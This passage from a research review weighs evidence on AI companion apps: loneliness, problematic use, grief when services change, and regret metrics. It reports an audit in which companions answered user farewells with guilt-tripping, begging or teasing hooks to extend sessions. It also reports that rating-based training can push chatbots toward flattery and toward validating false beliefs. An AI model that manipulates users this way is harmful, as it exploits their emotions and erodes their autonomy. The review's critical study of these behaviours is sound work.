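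The trial also covered only fairly light use. People had to chat for at least five minutes a day and averaged 5.3 minutes. The heaviest user averaged just under 28 minutes, which many companion users might consider a short conversation. Scores for problematic use started close to the bottom of the scale. A link found within such a narrow range may not hold for someone who chats for four hours a night. It could be weaker or stronger.

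### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Both trials fixed a minimum amount of chatting, so neither could show what happens when someone wants to stop. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied users trying to leave in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They first used three collections of real conversations to check whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Between 11% and 23% of conversations contained a farewell, and among the longest ones the share could exceed half.

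They then audited six popular companion apps, sending 200 farewells to each. GPT-4o, playing the user, exchanged four messages with the companion before the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. Two of the researchers independently judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. They found manipulation in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. They found none on Flourish, a wellbeing app run as a public benefit corporation. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish would lower it to 31%.

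When users said goodbye, some companions' replies said they were leaving too soon or implied that the companion would suffer if abandoned. Other replies pressed for an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, ignored the goodbye, or described physically stopping the user from leaving.

Training targets alone do not seem to explain the differences between apps. MiniMax, which makes Talkie, treats session length as a sign of satisfaction, and Talkie had one of the highest rates. But Chai's developers have described training a model specifically to keep conversations going, and Chai had the lowest rate of the five commercial companion apps. The characters may explain part of the difference. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a jealous lover in a romance may be clingy because somebody wrote the character that way. The audit also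 used simulated users in very short conversations, so it cannot show how often real users receive such replies.

### Whether clingy replies keep people chatting

To test the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4. Participants then had to send a farewell, received one of six replies, and could leave at once or carry on for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people imagined using an app from a fictional company, saw one of the replies, and said how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table gives the averages from both experiments.

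| Companion's reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than the neutral one. De Freitas and colleagues report increases in engagement of up to 14 times. That figure is so high mainly because hardly anybody wrote anything after the neutral reply. The most effective manipulative reply kept people chatting for about 80 seconds longer.

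Participants also reported how they had felt when they read the reply. When the companion hinted that it had one more thing to say, curiosity explained much of the increase in messages. Anger helped to explain the extra messages after all five manipulative replies, as people wrote back to object. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the increase. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the same hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100 and left enjoyment unchanged at about 57. It worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15, so it didn't depend on a long-standing bond.

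Some of the extra engagement came from people trying to leave politely, though a system that counted messages would have recorded it as continued interest. The researchers read a sample of conversations in which the participant had written at least one more message. In about 75% of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they did so politely or softened their reply in some other way.

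This is the clearest experimental evidence that a chatbot's wording can prolong a session without making it more enjoyable. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the hint makes the conversation more moreish, because it brings the user back for another message after they meant to stop. This effect doesn't amount to compulsive use. The researchers decided when participants should say goodbye, so some may have been happy to continue, and each person received only one such reply in one session. Regular users might learn to ignore the trick, or it might keep them chatting a few minutes longer every night.

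Three of the five tactics (grabbing the user's arm, begging them to stay and demanding an answer) also made people more likely to say they would quit, so a company that wanted to keep its customers would have a reason to remove them. The most effective tactic, hinting at something left unsaid, did not have this effect, so market pressure might not remove it. But people were reacting to an imaginary app, and someone who saw the same hint every evening might come to resent it.

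### Early signs over a year

Suh and colleagues followed people for longer than either trial did. They studied 114 American adults who had taken part in a five-week experiment in the summer of 2024 and answered another survey a year later. The survey covered 13 AI products, both general assistants and companion apps, so its results are not specific to companions.

In the original experiment, some participants used a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day to talk about personal matters, such as their feelings and struggles. The rest carried on as normal. A year later, the two groups did not differ detectably in problematic use. This is encouraging because the researchers assigned people to the groups rather than letting them choose. But with only 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

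Problematic use was rare in Suh and colleagues' survey. The average score was 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and nearly a quarter of people disagreed with every item. Seven people, or 6.1%, scored above the midpoint, and nobody's average reached "somewhat agree". The survey left out two of the original scale's items, including the one about trying unsuccessfully to cut down, because it overlapped with another measure in the survey. That item comes closest to the definition of compulsive use, so the score measures compulsive use only indirectly.

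People's reasons for using AI in 2024 helped predict their scores in 2025. Those who had reported any wish to use it for escape scored about half a point higher than those who had reported none, and the same was true of social contact. Using AI for entertainment or for practical purposes also predicted higher scores. When the researchers analysed all four motives together, none was a clearly stronger predictor than the others, so the strength of a person's motivation may matter as much as its type.

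Suh and colleagues found that using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for about 60% of the association between overall motivation and later problematic use, while frequency of use accounted for 18%. They conclude that why people use AI is a better warning sign than how much they use it.

That conclusion is plausible but uncertain. The problematic-use scale includes turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, and the measure of purpose covers using AI to manage feelings, so a single habit could raise someone's score on both. The researchers also measured purpose and problematic use in the same survey, so they can't tell which came first. They had not measured problematic use in 2024, so some people may already have had the problem when they described their motives.

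Older participants scored higher, which is surprising because younger adults in the UK sample were more likely to have used AI for companionship. But only three of the 114 participants were aged 25 or under, so the study provides very little evidence about the age group the public worries about most.

The 35 people who finished the original experiment but not the follow-up were more impulsive than those who completed both, and 74% of them had reported a mental-health condition, compared with 47% of those who completed both. If such people are more prone to problematic use, 6.1% is an underestimate. Dropout was a larger problem in *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a year-long study of wellbeing among Character.AI users, in which only 439 of 1,182 people answered the second survey. Of those, 108 no longer used chatbots, so many people evidently can stop. The 743 who didn't reply could include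 people who had lost interest and people who were still chatting every night.

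## Are long-term users of AI companions better or worse off?

People who choose to chat with an AI companion every night can end up more or less lonely than they would have been without it. In experiments, people feel less lonely straight after a chat. Over a year, heavier users report slightly lower wellbeing than lighter users, but nobody has established whether the companion is the cause. The evidence covers chat with companion apps and general assistants, not video generated for one viewer.

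### Relief after a conversation

The best evidence of benefit comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), in which De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues ran several randomised experiments. In one, people spent 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with a stranger, using YouTube or doing nothing. Another group chatted with an AI that posed as a person. Everyone rated their loneliness from 0 to 100 before and after.

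| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| AI that they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The AI companion reduced loneliness by 6.8 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the stranger reduced it by 7.1. The 3.1-point drop after YouTube was not statistically significant, but the groups were so small that this is weak evidence that a chatbot works better than YouTube. The researchers excluded about half of their recruits for failing a survey comprehension check, though including them gave similar results.

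In a second experiment, one group talked to a GPT-4 companion with memory for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a comparison group only reported how lonely they felt. Among the 314 people who completed the week with the companion, loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points during each session. The relief doesn't seem to have lasted until the next day, since users started their sessions about as lonely as people without a companion. Users averaged 36.6 before their sessions, and the comparison group scored 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on days 2, 3 and 5.

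Another experiment, with 1,381 people, tested which features of a chatbot reduce loneliness. A caring companion reduced it by 8.7 points, while an assistant instructed to be formal and unemotional reduced it by 2.1. A chatbot that would only discuss grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion made no difference. Users rated the companion 71 out of 100 for making them feel heard and the assistant 25, and this gap accounted for much of the difference in their effects on loneliness. Warmth can evidently help in a single session, although it had no detectable effect on loneliness by the end of Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial.

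### Longer trials and reports of prevented suicide

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews later research that uses tougher comparisons. In one trial, texting a companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen person did, though the human pairs had met briefly face to face, which may have given them an advantage. In another, 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on people's relationships, and at a follow-up four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming.

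In a six-week trial by researchers including De Freitas, college students who received a companion designed to improve wellbeing reported less loneliness, higher wellbeing and a stronger connection to their university than students who did not. The comparison group received nothing, so part of the benefit could have come from expecting to feel better or from having a daily routine.

The most serious benefit users report is an end to suicidal thoughts. De Freitas describes a survey by Maples and colleagues in which 30 of 1,006 students who used Replika (3%) wrote, unprompted, that it had halted their suicidal thinking. But the survey had no comparison group, so it is unclear what would have happened to those 30 people without the app. It also covered only current users, so it would have missed anyone who had given up on Replika or died. The count could also be too low, since other students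 may have had the same experience without mentioning it. De Freitas also cites audits in which companion apps often responded inappropriately to depression, anxiety and thoughts of self-harm.

### A year of Character.AI use

*Living with AI Companions* followed people for much longer than these trials, but didn't assign anyone to use a chatbot. The researchers surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how intensively people used chatbots, how much they used them for companionship, and how willing they were to disclose personal matters. They scored wellbeing by averaging six ratings of life satisfaction, good feelings, bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support.

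People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later. Those with heavier use at the follow-up had slightly lower wellbeing, even after the researchers adjusted for wellbeing at the start. To see whether time with other people could explain this, they multiplied two associations, both in standard deviations:

indirect association = (use → time with people) × (time with people → wellbeing) = −0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

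People whose use was one standard deviation heavier spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. Each standard deviation decrease in that time was associated with wellbeing about 0.14 standard deviations lower. Multiplying the two gives an indirect association between heavier use and wellbeing of about −0.02. The results for companionship and self-disclosure were also about −0.02. In a separate calculation, the indirect association between early use and later wellbeing through continued use was −0.02 to −0.03. On the seven-point wellbeing scale, effects of this size amount to at most about 0.05 of a point.

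The researchers conclude that lower in-person contact mainly explains the link between use and wellbeing, but their estimates only partly support this. An association of −0.05 to −0.06 remained after they accounted for in-person time. It was not statistically significant, but it was more than twice as large as the part of the link explained by in-person time.

Cause and effect are also uncertain. The researchers measured in-person time only at the follow-up, so they can't tell whether it had fallen. As in Fang and colleagues' trial, events during the study, such as illness or a move to a new city, could have affected both chatbot use and wellbeing, and the analysis did not adjust for them. Three of the six wellbeing ratings concern loneliness, belonging and support, so some link between wellbeing and in-person time is almost inevitable.

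Dropout is another problem. Many of those who did not return had left the recruitment site, where 60% of the original sample were no longer active. But at the start, the people who returned had used chatbots less intensively and had lower wellbeing than those who didn't. The researchers corrected for this by estimating each person's chance of returning from such characteristics, but the correction can't fully account for what happened to people after the first survey. The study exaggerates the harm if heavy users who were thriving were especially likely to drop out, and understates it if those who were struggling most were.

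### What Replika users wrote before and after

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, a team led by Aalto University in Finland, used Reddit posts to look back at how people wrote before they had a companion. They identified people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" on a Replika forum, and compared each person's posts from the year before they first appeared on such a forum with those from the year after. The study covered nearly 2,000 users, according to *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, an announcement from the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology.

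There were three comparison groups: people who posted on forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who did not post about AI assistants at all. Yuan and colleagues first estimated how likely each person was to become a Replika user, judging by their earlier posts. This estimate took in how often they posted, which words they used, and signs of loneliness, depression and other distress. The researchers then compared Replika users with people from the other groups who had similar estimates, looking at changes over time rather than levels:

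estimated effect = (after − before for Replika users) − (after − before for similar people)

Suppose 4% of posts in both groups showed signs of loneliness in the first year, and this rose to 7% among Replika users and 5% among the others. The estimated effect would be the difference between the two increases, which is 2 percentage points. Subtracting one increase from the other removes influences that affected both groups equally, such as a change in how Reddit works.

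Replika users' language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts increased relative to the comparison groups. They also expressed more grief and wrote more about relationships, and the researchers present these two changes as the more favourable part of mixed results.

This method cannot account for a misfortune that happens just before someone starts using a companion. A man whose wife leaves him in March might download Replika in April and write about loneliness all summer, and nothing in his earlier posts would distinguish him from his match. This is a realistic worry because the 18 companion users the team interviewed often said they had turned to AI when they were lonely, grieving or going through a breakup. Joining a forum about companionship also gives people somewhere to discuss feelings they already had. Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, early in the period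 the team drew its users from, so some of the distress may have been about that change.

### Different kinds of user

An average could hide the fact that some users benefit while others suffer. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) looked for distinct groups among 467 British and American adults who used AI socially, three-quarters of them with general assistants such as ChatGPT. It used latent profile analysis, which groups people who give similar combinations of answers. The answers covered people's practical motives, how enriching they found the exchanges, how in tune with the AI they felt, whether they thought it had feelings, and how far it seemed part of themselves.

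The table gives each group's average loneliness and sense of connection, both on seven-point scales.

| Profile | Share of users | Sense of connection | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 6.00 | 2.63 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 5.10 | 3.39 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 4.29 | 3.92 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 2.67 | 4.05 |

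The profiles accounted for 34% of the variation in people's sense of connection but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. The link with connection is strong partly because the measures overlap. Closeness to the AI helps define the profiles, and the questions about connection cover how the AI affects feelings of closeness and care. Sahandi and Banks suggest that AI may satisfy immediate needs for connection without resolving a broader lack of human contact.

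The most attached users were the least lonely, but there were only about 30 of them. Their companions may have made them less lonely, or they may bond easily with anyone. They also had the strongest practical motives of any group, so the profiles do not separate people who want a tool from people who want a friend. Attachment did not require a belief that the AI had feelings, since even the most attached group averaged 3.94 out of 7 on that question, just below the midpoint.

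### Do companions attract lonely people or isolate them?

The link between heavy use and low wellbeing has three plausible explanations. Lonely people may seek out AI companions, the companions may displace human contact, or both may happen and reinforce each other.

There is good evidence that lonely people seek out AI companions. In the survey by Maples and colleagues, 90% of the Replika users were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student populations. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* reports that loneliness came up in 19.5% of Replika's App Store reviews and 0.4% of ChatGPT's. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people with smaller offline social networks were more likely to use a chatbot mainly for companionship. But using a companion could still make people who were already lonely lonelier.

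AI companions could displace human relationships by taking up users' time. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the Aalto researchers, suggests that an always-supportive companion also makes human relationships seem more demanding by comparison, so that people gradually stop reaching out. De Freitas proposes that some users come to feel responsible for a companion that seems needy, and give it care they would otherwise have given to people. Neither Aledavood's idea nor De Freitas's has been tested directly. De Freitas also cites a survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which a third had chosen an AI companion over a real person for an important conversation, though some of them may have had nobody suitable to talk to.

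The randomised trials found no sign that companions quickly displace human contact. Kirk and colleagues found no effect on social connection after a month, and the three-week trial against word games found none on people's relationships. But a few minutes of chat a day takes little time away from anyone, so companions could still displace human contact among people who chat for hours. Fang and colleagues found that people who chose to use ChatGPT more were lonelier, which fits all three explanations.

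Chatbot use and loss of human contact could plausibly also reinforce each other. Someone who loses touch with a friend might chat more with a companion, then turn down the next invitation to see people. Testing this would require measuring chatbot use and human contact repeatedly, which the Character.AI study did not do.

The best-supported explanation is that loneliness leads people to use AI companions, and this probably accounts for much of the link. If the Character.AI estimates are roughly right, displacement does very little harm on average over a year, though a few people could be seriously harmed while others benefit.

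### When a companion changes or disappears

A companion that makes its user's life better can still hurt them when the company alters it or shuts it down. De Freitas describes research in which Replika users said they felt closer to their companion than to anybody except a family member. They expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet.

Do and colleagues compiled 30 such disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Eleven involved the loss of a whole service, character or model. Others changed the underlying model or restricted what people could discuss, how long they could chat, or how much of their history they could see. In 20 cases the company gave users inadequate notice, and in 22 it offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations. Half of the disruptions happened for safety, legal or regulatory reasons.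 Character.AI, for example, barred under-18s from open-ended chat after a 14-year-old user's suicide, and some users found the loss of access very distressing.

For 19 of these events, the researchers analysed about 7.1 million posts and comments from the platforms' Reddit forums. They used the previous 90 days to estimate what each forum would have looked like without the disruption, adjusting for trends on forums about films, mental health and Alexa. After an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. If 10 posts in 1,000 had expressed suicidal thoughts before, this rise would bring the number to about 11. Stress then fell by about 0.4% a day relative to its earlier trend, fast enough to cancel the initial rise in about two weeks.

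When a company removed something the relationship depended on, such as a particular model or romantic role-play, the odds of suicidal language rose by a further 46% compared with other changes. Because there were so few events, the plausible range is 10% to 91%. Where users got no practical help, the odds of loneliness rose by a further 49%.

These estimates may be too high for disruptions in general, because the researchers mostly included events that had provoked documented complaints. Upset users may also post more than contented ones, which would make a forum's posts more negative even if few users felt worse. Grief does not show that a companion harmed someone, since people grieve for things that were good for them.

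Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, argue that a companion can also cause harm because the relationship has no natural end. Human relationships end through death, distance, conflict or changing priorities, but a companion can continue for as long as the company runs it. The user therefore has to be the one who leaves, and a subscription business has little reason to make that easier. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who worried about what would happen to the companion if they could no longer talk to it, and cite others who felt guilty about deleting or neglecting theirs.

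Knox and colleagues count an AI companion as harmful if its user is worse off than they would have been without it or with a more responsibly designed one. By this definition, an app could relieve someone's loneliness and still harm them by making it needlessly painful to leave. The researchers offer hypotheses rather than tests, and they acknowledge that the end of a human relationship can also cause profound suffering.

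They suggest that companions could become more independent over time, or that their stories could reach a natural conclusion. Tamagotchis, the pocket-sized digital pets of the 1990s, had both good and bad endings. Neglected ones died, which upset the children who owned them, but some that grew up successfully found a partner and left. For endings that a company imposes, Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which advance warning reduced people's sense of loss, especially among those who were more attached.

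## Do people regret their use, and can a product measure that?

People regret their use when, looking back, they would rather not have spent the time or not have followed what the system told them. Regret differs from grief, because someone who mourns a lost AI companion may still be glad to have had it. Researchers have measured regret fairly well for social media and in a few studies of chatbots, but apparently never for video generated for one viewer. A provider that wants to know whether private media was good for its user will probably have to ask the user.

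### How much use people would rather avoid

The best evidence on unwanted use comes from an experiment that the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran in 2020 and reported in *Digital addiction* (2026). They recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app on their Android phones that recorded time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. More than half of the participants said they used their phones too much. About 40% wanted to cut their use by over a fifth, and about 42% wanted no change.

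Complaints alone are weak evidence of regret, so the researchers also tested whether people would act to limit their use. They let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day and usually could not be overridden on the spot. Nobody was paid to use the limits, but 89% did, and the group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day (16%) over 12 weeks. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. People who were happy with the time they spent on apps like Instagram would have no reason to pay for limits.

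For three weeks, another group earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their usual use. They used the apps 56 minutes a day less during that time, and were still using them 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group six weeks after the payments stopped. This suggests that use is partly a habit.

Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that people would spend 48 fewer minutes a day on social media, a 31% reduction, if they had no self-control problems. That is more than twice the reduction the limits produced, so the estimate depends heavily on the model. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

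Overuse on this scale can still leave people better off with the product than without it. The researchers estimate that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year, while estimates of the value people get from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion.

The experiment predates the boom in short videos, did not cover chatbots, and used a sample that was not typical of American adults. Its surveys also guided participants through setting their limits, which probably made the limits more effective. The original paper, *Digital Addiction* (2022), also found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems. That weakens Kleinberg and colleagues' assumption that users can predict how much they will benefit from a session.

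### Which sessions people regret

Time limits show what people want in advance. *Before You Scroll Again* measured what they regret afterwards by surveying 21 people, mostly undergraduates, after a total of 1,445 social media sessions over a week. Regret averaged 3.46 on a scale from 1 to 7. The video apps YouTube and TikTok averaged 3.80 and 3.61, and LinkedIn averaged 1.70. About 80% of the variation was between sessions by the same person, so regret depended much more on the session than on the person.

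People regretted long sessions only slightly more than short ones (correlation 0.20). Regret was more strongly correlated with how far they felt they had overrun the time they meant to spend (0.48). When the researchers analysed both together, the effect of length halved and the effect of the overrun barely changed. Regret was also higher after midnight, even after accounting for night sessions being longer.

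People reported their original intention and their regret in the same survey after the session, so someone who was annoyed with themselves may have remembered a stricter plan than they started with. But larger studies that the paper reviews had similar findings. Lukoff and colleagues studied 86,402 app sessions and found that a session's length predicted neither how meaningful nor how problematic it felt. Cho and colleagues found that people rarely regretted messaging or posting but often regretted scrolling through a feed. If that pattern extends to AI, a generated feed would cause more regret than a companion chat, where the user has to write something.

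### Regret over chatbots

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), the largest trial to measure regret over chatbot use, tested whether personalisation increases it. In the trial, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot received summaries of the person's earlier chats, another received a survey-based profile, and a third had no information about them. People who used the personalised versions did not report significantly more regret about what they had shared or decided than people who used the third. The differences were 0.08 standard deviations for the version with chat summaries and 0.13 for the one with the survey profile.

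The researchers designed the trial to detect differences of about 0.3, so it could easily have missed an effect this small. Five days is also a short time for relationship advice to go wrong. And because everyone used a chatbot, the trial cannot show whether people would have had fewer regrets without one.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for "disempowerment". This means that a conversation leads the user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. Severe potential for false beliefs, the most common severe type, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

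In one group of about 50 cases, users sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and often regretted it immediately. Some wrote, "It wasn't me." In another group of about 50, users came to believe conspiracy theories or other delusions that Claude had validated. Some ended relationships or lost money as a result, but most still held these beliefs and expressed no regret. Measuring regret can therefore detect harms that users recognise, but it can miss harms that have changed how they see the world.

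Sharma and colleagues could see only one conversation at a time, so they would have missed anyone who had regrets a week later and did not tell Claude. Their cases also concern following a chatbot's output rather than spending too long with it. The evidence on lost time is mainly users' own comments. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), one user described talking to a character at night "when I should be asleep", while others said that chatbots had done them no harm or made them happy.

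### Staying because other people stay

People sometimes keep using a product they wish did not exist. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) studied this among more than 1,000 American college students. They asked how much students would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, first alone and then when other participants on their campus were also being asked to leave. They also asked how much students would pay, or need to be paid, to have every participant on their campus, themselves included, leave. To encourage honest answers, they told students that some of their choices could be carried out.

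| What students were valuing | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Their own access, if others stay | $55 | $47 |
| Their own access, if some others leave | $39 | $37 |
| The platform's presence on campus, current users only | −$24 | −$6 |
| The platform's presence on campus, non-users included | −$43 | −$9 |

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025) estimates that the average TikTok user would have to be paid $55 to leave the platform while others stayed, but would pay $24 for everyone to leave. The paper explains that the usual way of estimating a product's value captures only the first figure and misses the harm to people who don't use the product. Among users who wished the platform could be switched off for everyone but stayed on it, 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram said the main reason was fear of missing out.

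The size of the effect depends on the question asked. Although 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on having the app on campus, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. For a maps app, which has no social side, 5% of all participants would prefer a world without it.

People who wish they had never started using private media probably keep using it out of enjoyment, habit, attachment, poor self-control or a lack of better company. Fear of missing out cannot explain it, because if your friends each have an AI companion that talks only to them, you miss no shared jokes or invitations by not having one. You can also quit without persuading them to quit.

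Continued use of a companion app is therefore somewhat better evidence of benefit than continued use of Instagram, because people don't stay on a companion app to keep up with friends. Time limits should also be easier to live with for the same reason. Both points are inferences, because nobody has repeated the experiment with companion apps. They would not apply to Sora or Vibes, where people shared what they made.

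### Session length, return visits and instant ratings

Providers can easily measure session length, but it doesn't show whether people regret the time they spent, and maximising it can favour content that is merely hard to leave. A provider could estimate regret better by asking people at the start how long they mean to stay and then measuring how far they overrun. Users could answer with one tap. But if developers trained the system to reduce the overrun, it might do so by persuading people to plan longer sessions.

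Retention, the share of users who come back after a week or a month, is also easy to measure but takes longer. It partly reflects users' judgement, because people tend to drop products that are no longer worth their time. But the payments in Allcott and colleagues' experiment showed that current use affects later use, so some people come back out of habit. Training a companion to maximise retention would reward it for encouraging habit and attachment, and would count a lonely user who made friends and left as a failure.

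An instant rating, such as a thumbs-up, is an easy way for users to give an opinion, but it records how an answer felt before they acted on it. Sharma and colleagues studied more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average where users had already acted against their own values, partly because the signs used to identify these cases often included expressions of regret.

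The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. Even so, they suggest that a system trained on thumbs-ups could learn to encourage false beliefs as well as to flatter users, as OpenAI found GPT-4o doing. Instant ratings also miss effects on the rest of a person's life. In Akbulut and colleagues' trial, people found the chatbot more useful with each session, but by the end, those using the version with memory or the version without personal information had become less comfortable asking other people for advice.

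### Asking again later

A delayed rating gives people time to find out whether an answer was any good. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE to collect such ratings. It works as follows:

1. A language model checks whether a chatbot conversation concerns one of nine topics that often lead to action, such as travel, shopping or relationships.
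2. If so, the user rates the conversation for qualities such as trust, relevance and accuracy.
3. The extension watches the user's Gmail for a message on the same topic with similar wording, such as a hotel confirmation.
4. When one appears, the extension shows the user the old conversation and asks them to rate it again.

Eight people used BITE for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart on average. Their trust changed between the two ratings for 40 conversations, and fell for 32 of those. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned the policy had been repealed.

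The fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), but the researchers tested five qualities, and with five independent tests there is a 21% chance of at least one result that strong by luck. Most conversations were about homework. The method would also be hard to apply to companion chat, because a harm such as a sleepless night doesn't generate a confirmation email that could prompt a follow-up question. A companion app would have to ask at a fixed time, perhaps the next afternoon.

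Delayed ratings take a long time to collect, and many users will not answer. *RLHS* (2025) avoids the wait by simulating what happens after the user acts on an answer and collecting feedback on the simulated outcome. In a human study, people used a chatbot to choose a product and later learned more about how their choice had turned out. At that point, those whose chatbot was trained on simulated hindsight gave significantly better ratings than those whose chatbot was trained on immediate feedback. Simulating how a year of nightly conversations affects somebody's friendships would be far harder than simulating a purchase, which only needs to reveal whether the product has the promised feature.

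Training on delayed ratings would favour advice that turns out well, but also advice too vague to turn out badly. If a companion told its user to "do what feels right", the user would rarely blame it for the result.

### Weighting feedback by expected welfare

Another 2026 proposal concerns whose feedback to collect. Human ratings are expensive, so developers often have an AI guess what people would prefer, and it guesses better for some people than for others. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, choose which comparisons to put to real people by estimating the gain in "welfare" from each answer:

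gain ≈ expected improvement in accuracy × importance of the person × (current accuracy + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

Accuracy means how well the training data represents a person's preferences, up to 1. The developer sets each person's importance, and a lower ρ gives more weight to people whom the data represents badly. With ρ = −5, one of the settings in the paper, a person with an accuracy of 0.7 gets about 2.5 times the weight of someone with 0.9. In tests with synthetic preferences, getting true labels for 20% of comparisons closed 75 to 86% of the average gap between training on AI guesses alone and training on true labels alone.

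Welfare in this sense differs from wellbeing. If a user likes flattery, the method would help the system learn that preference more accurately. To weight feedback by its effect on people's lives, a developer would have to predict something like later regret, which is difficult. *Before You Scroll Again* tried to predict regret from phone and smartwatch data collected before each session, and the predictions were good enough to use for only 5 of 19 people.

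### Time well spent and the Sora test

Providers can also ask users whether their time was well spent, which lets users apply their own standards but occasionally interrupts them. Specific questions may work better than general ones. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they valued in AI answers with what they rewarded when rating them. People's general priorities did not detectably predict how much weight they gave to an answer's length, but their specific requests about length did, except when the request came from the same conversation as the ratings. The provider of a companion app might therefore learn more by asking whether last night's chat went on too long than by asking what the user wants from life. However, a system trained on the answers could learn to make users feel their time was well spent whether or not it was, for instance by telling them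 how much they had grown.

OpenAI set a broad test of regret for Sora. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote in his launch post, *Sora 2*, that most users, looking back on the past six months, should feel their lives were better than if they had not used the app. If they did not, OpenAI would make significant changes, and it would withdraw Sora if those failed. OpenAI also wrote in *Sora 2 is here* (2025) that it was "not optimizing for time spent in feed" and would regularly ask users about their wellbeing. By default, the feed favoured videos from people the user followed and videos likely to inspire the user to make their own.

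A product can favour creation over watching instead of optimising for watch time, but a person can also regret four hours of making clips. The ranking signals OpenAI listed in February 2026 included views, likes, comments, remixes and requests to see less of something. The list did not include answers to the wellbeing questions, though OpenAI presented it as a set of examples.

Altman's test also misses people who have quit, as would any survey of current users. Suppose 1,000 people try an app, 300 leave because it makes them miserable, and 400 of the remaining 700 say their lives are better. The app passes with 57%, although it helped only 40% of the people who tried it. A test that needs only a majority could also overlook serious harm to a minority.

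OpenAI had almost no time to apply the test as Altman described it. Sora launched on 30 September 2025, and OpenAI announced its closure on 24 March 2026, six days before the first public users could look back on six months of use. Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs as it shifts focus* (2026) and Axios both give commercial reasons for the decision, and neither suggests that users' answers played a part.

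While Sora was open, outsiders could study what they could see or make themselves. *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026) examined Sora 2's videos about depression. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) analysed public comments, in which viewers praised clips and debated whether the physics looked right. Anyone with an account could also check that the feed controls existed. But only OpenAI could confirm whether the ranking ignored time spent, or see how users answered the wellbeing questions. Its published principles did not include the wording of those questions or a commitment to release the results.

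### Wellbeing scales

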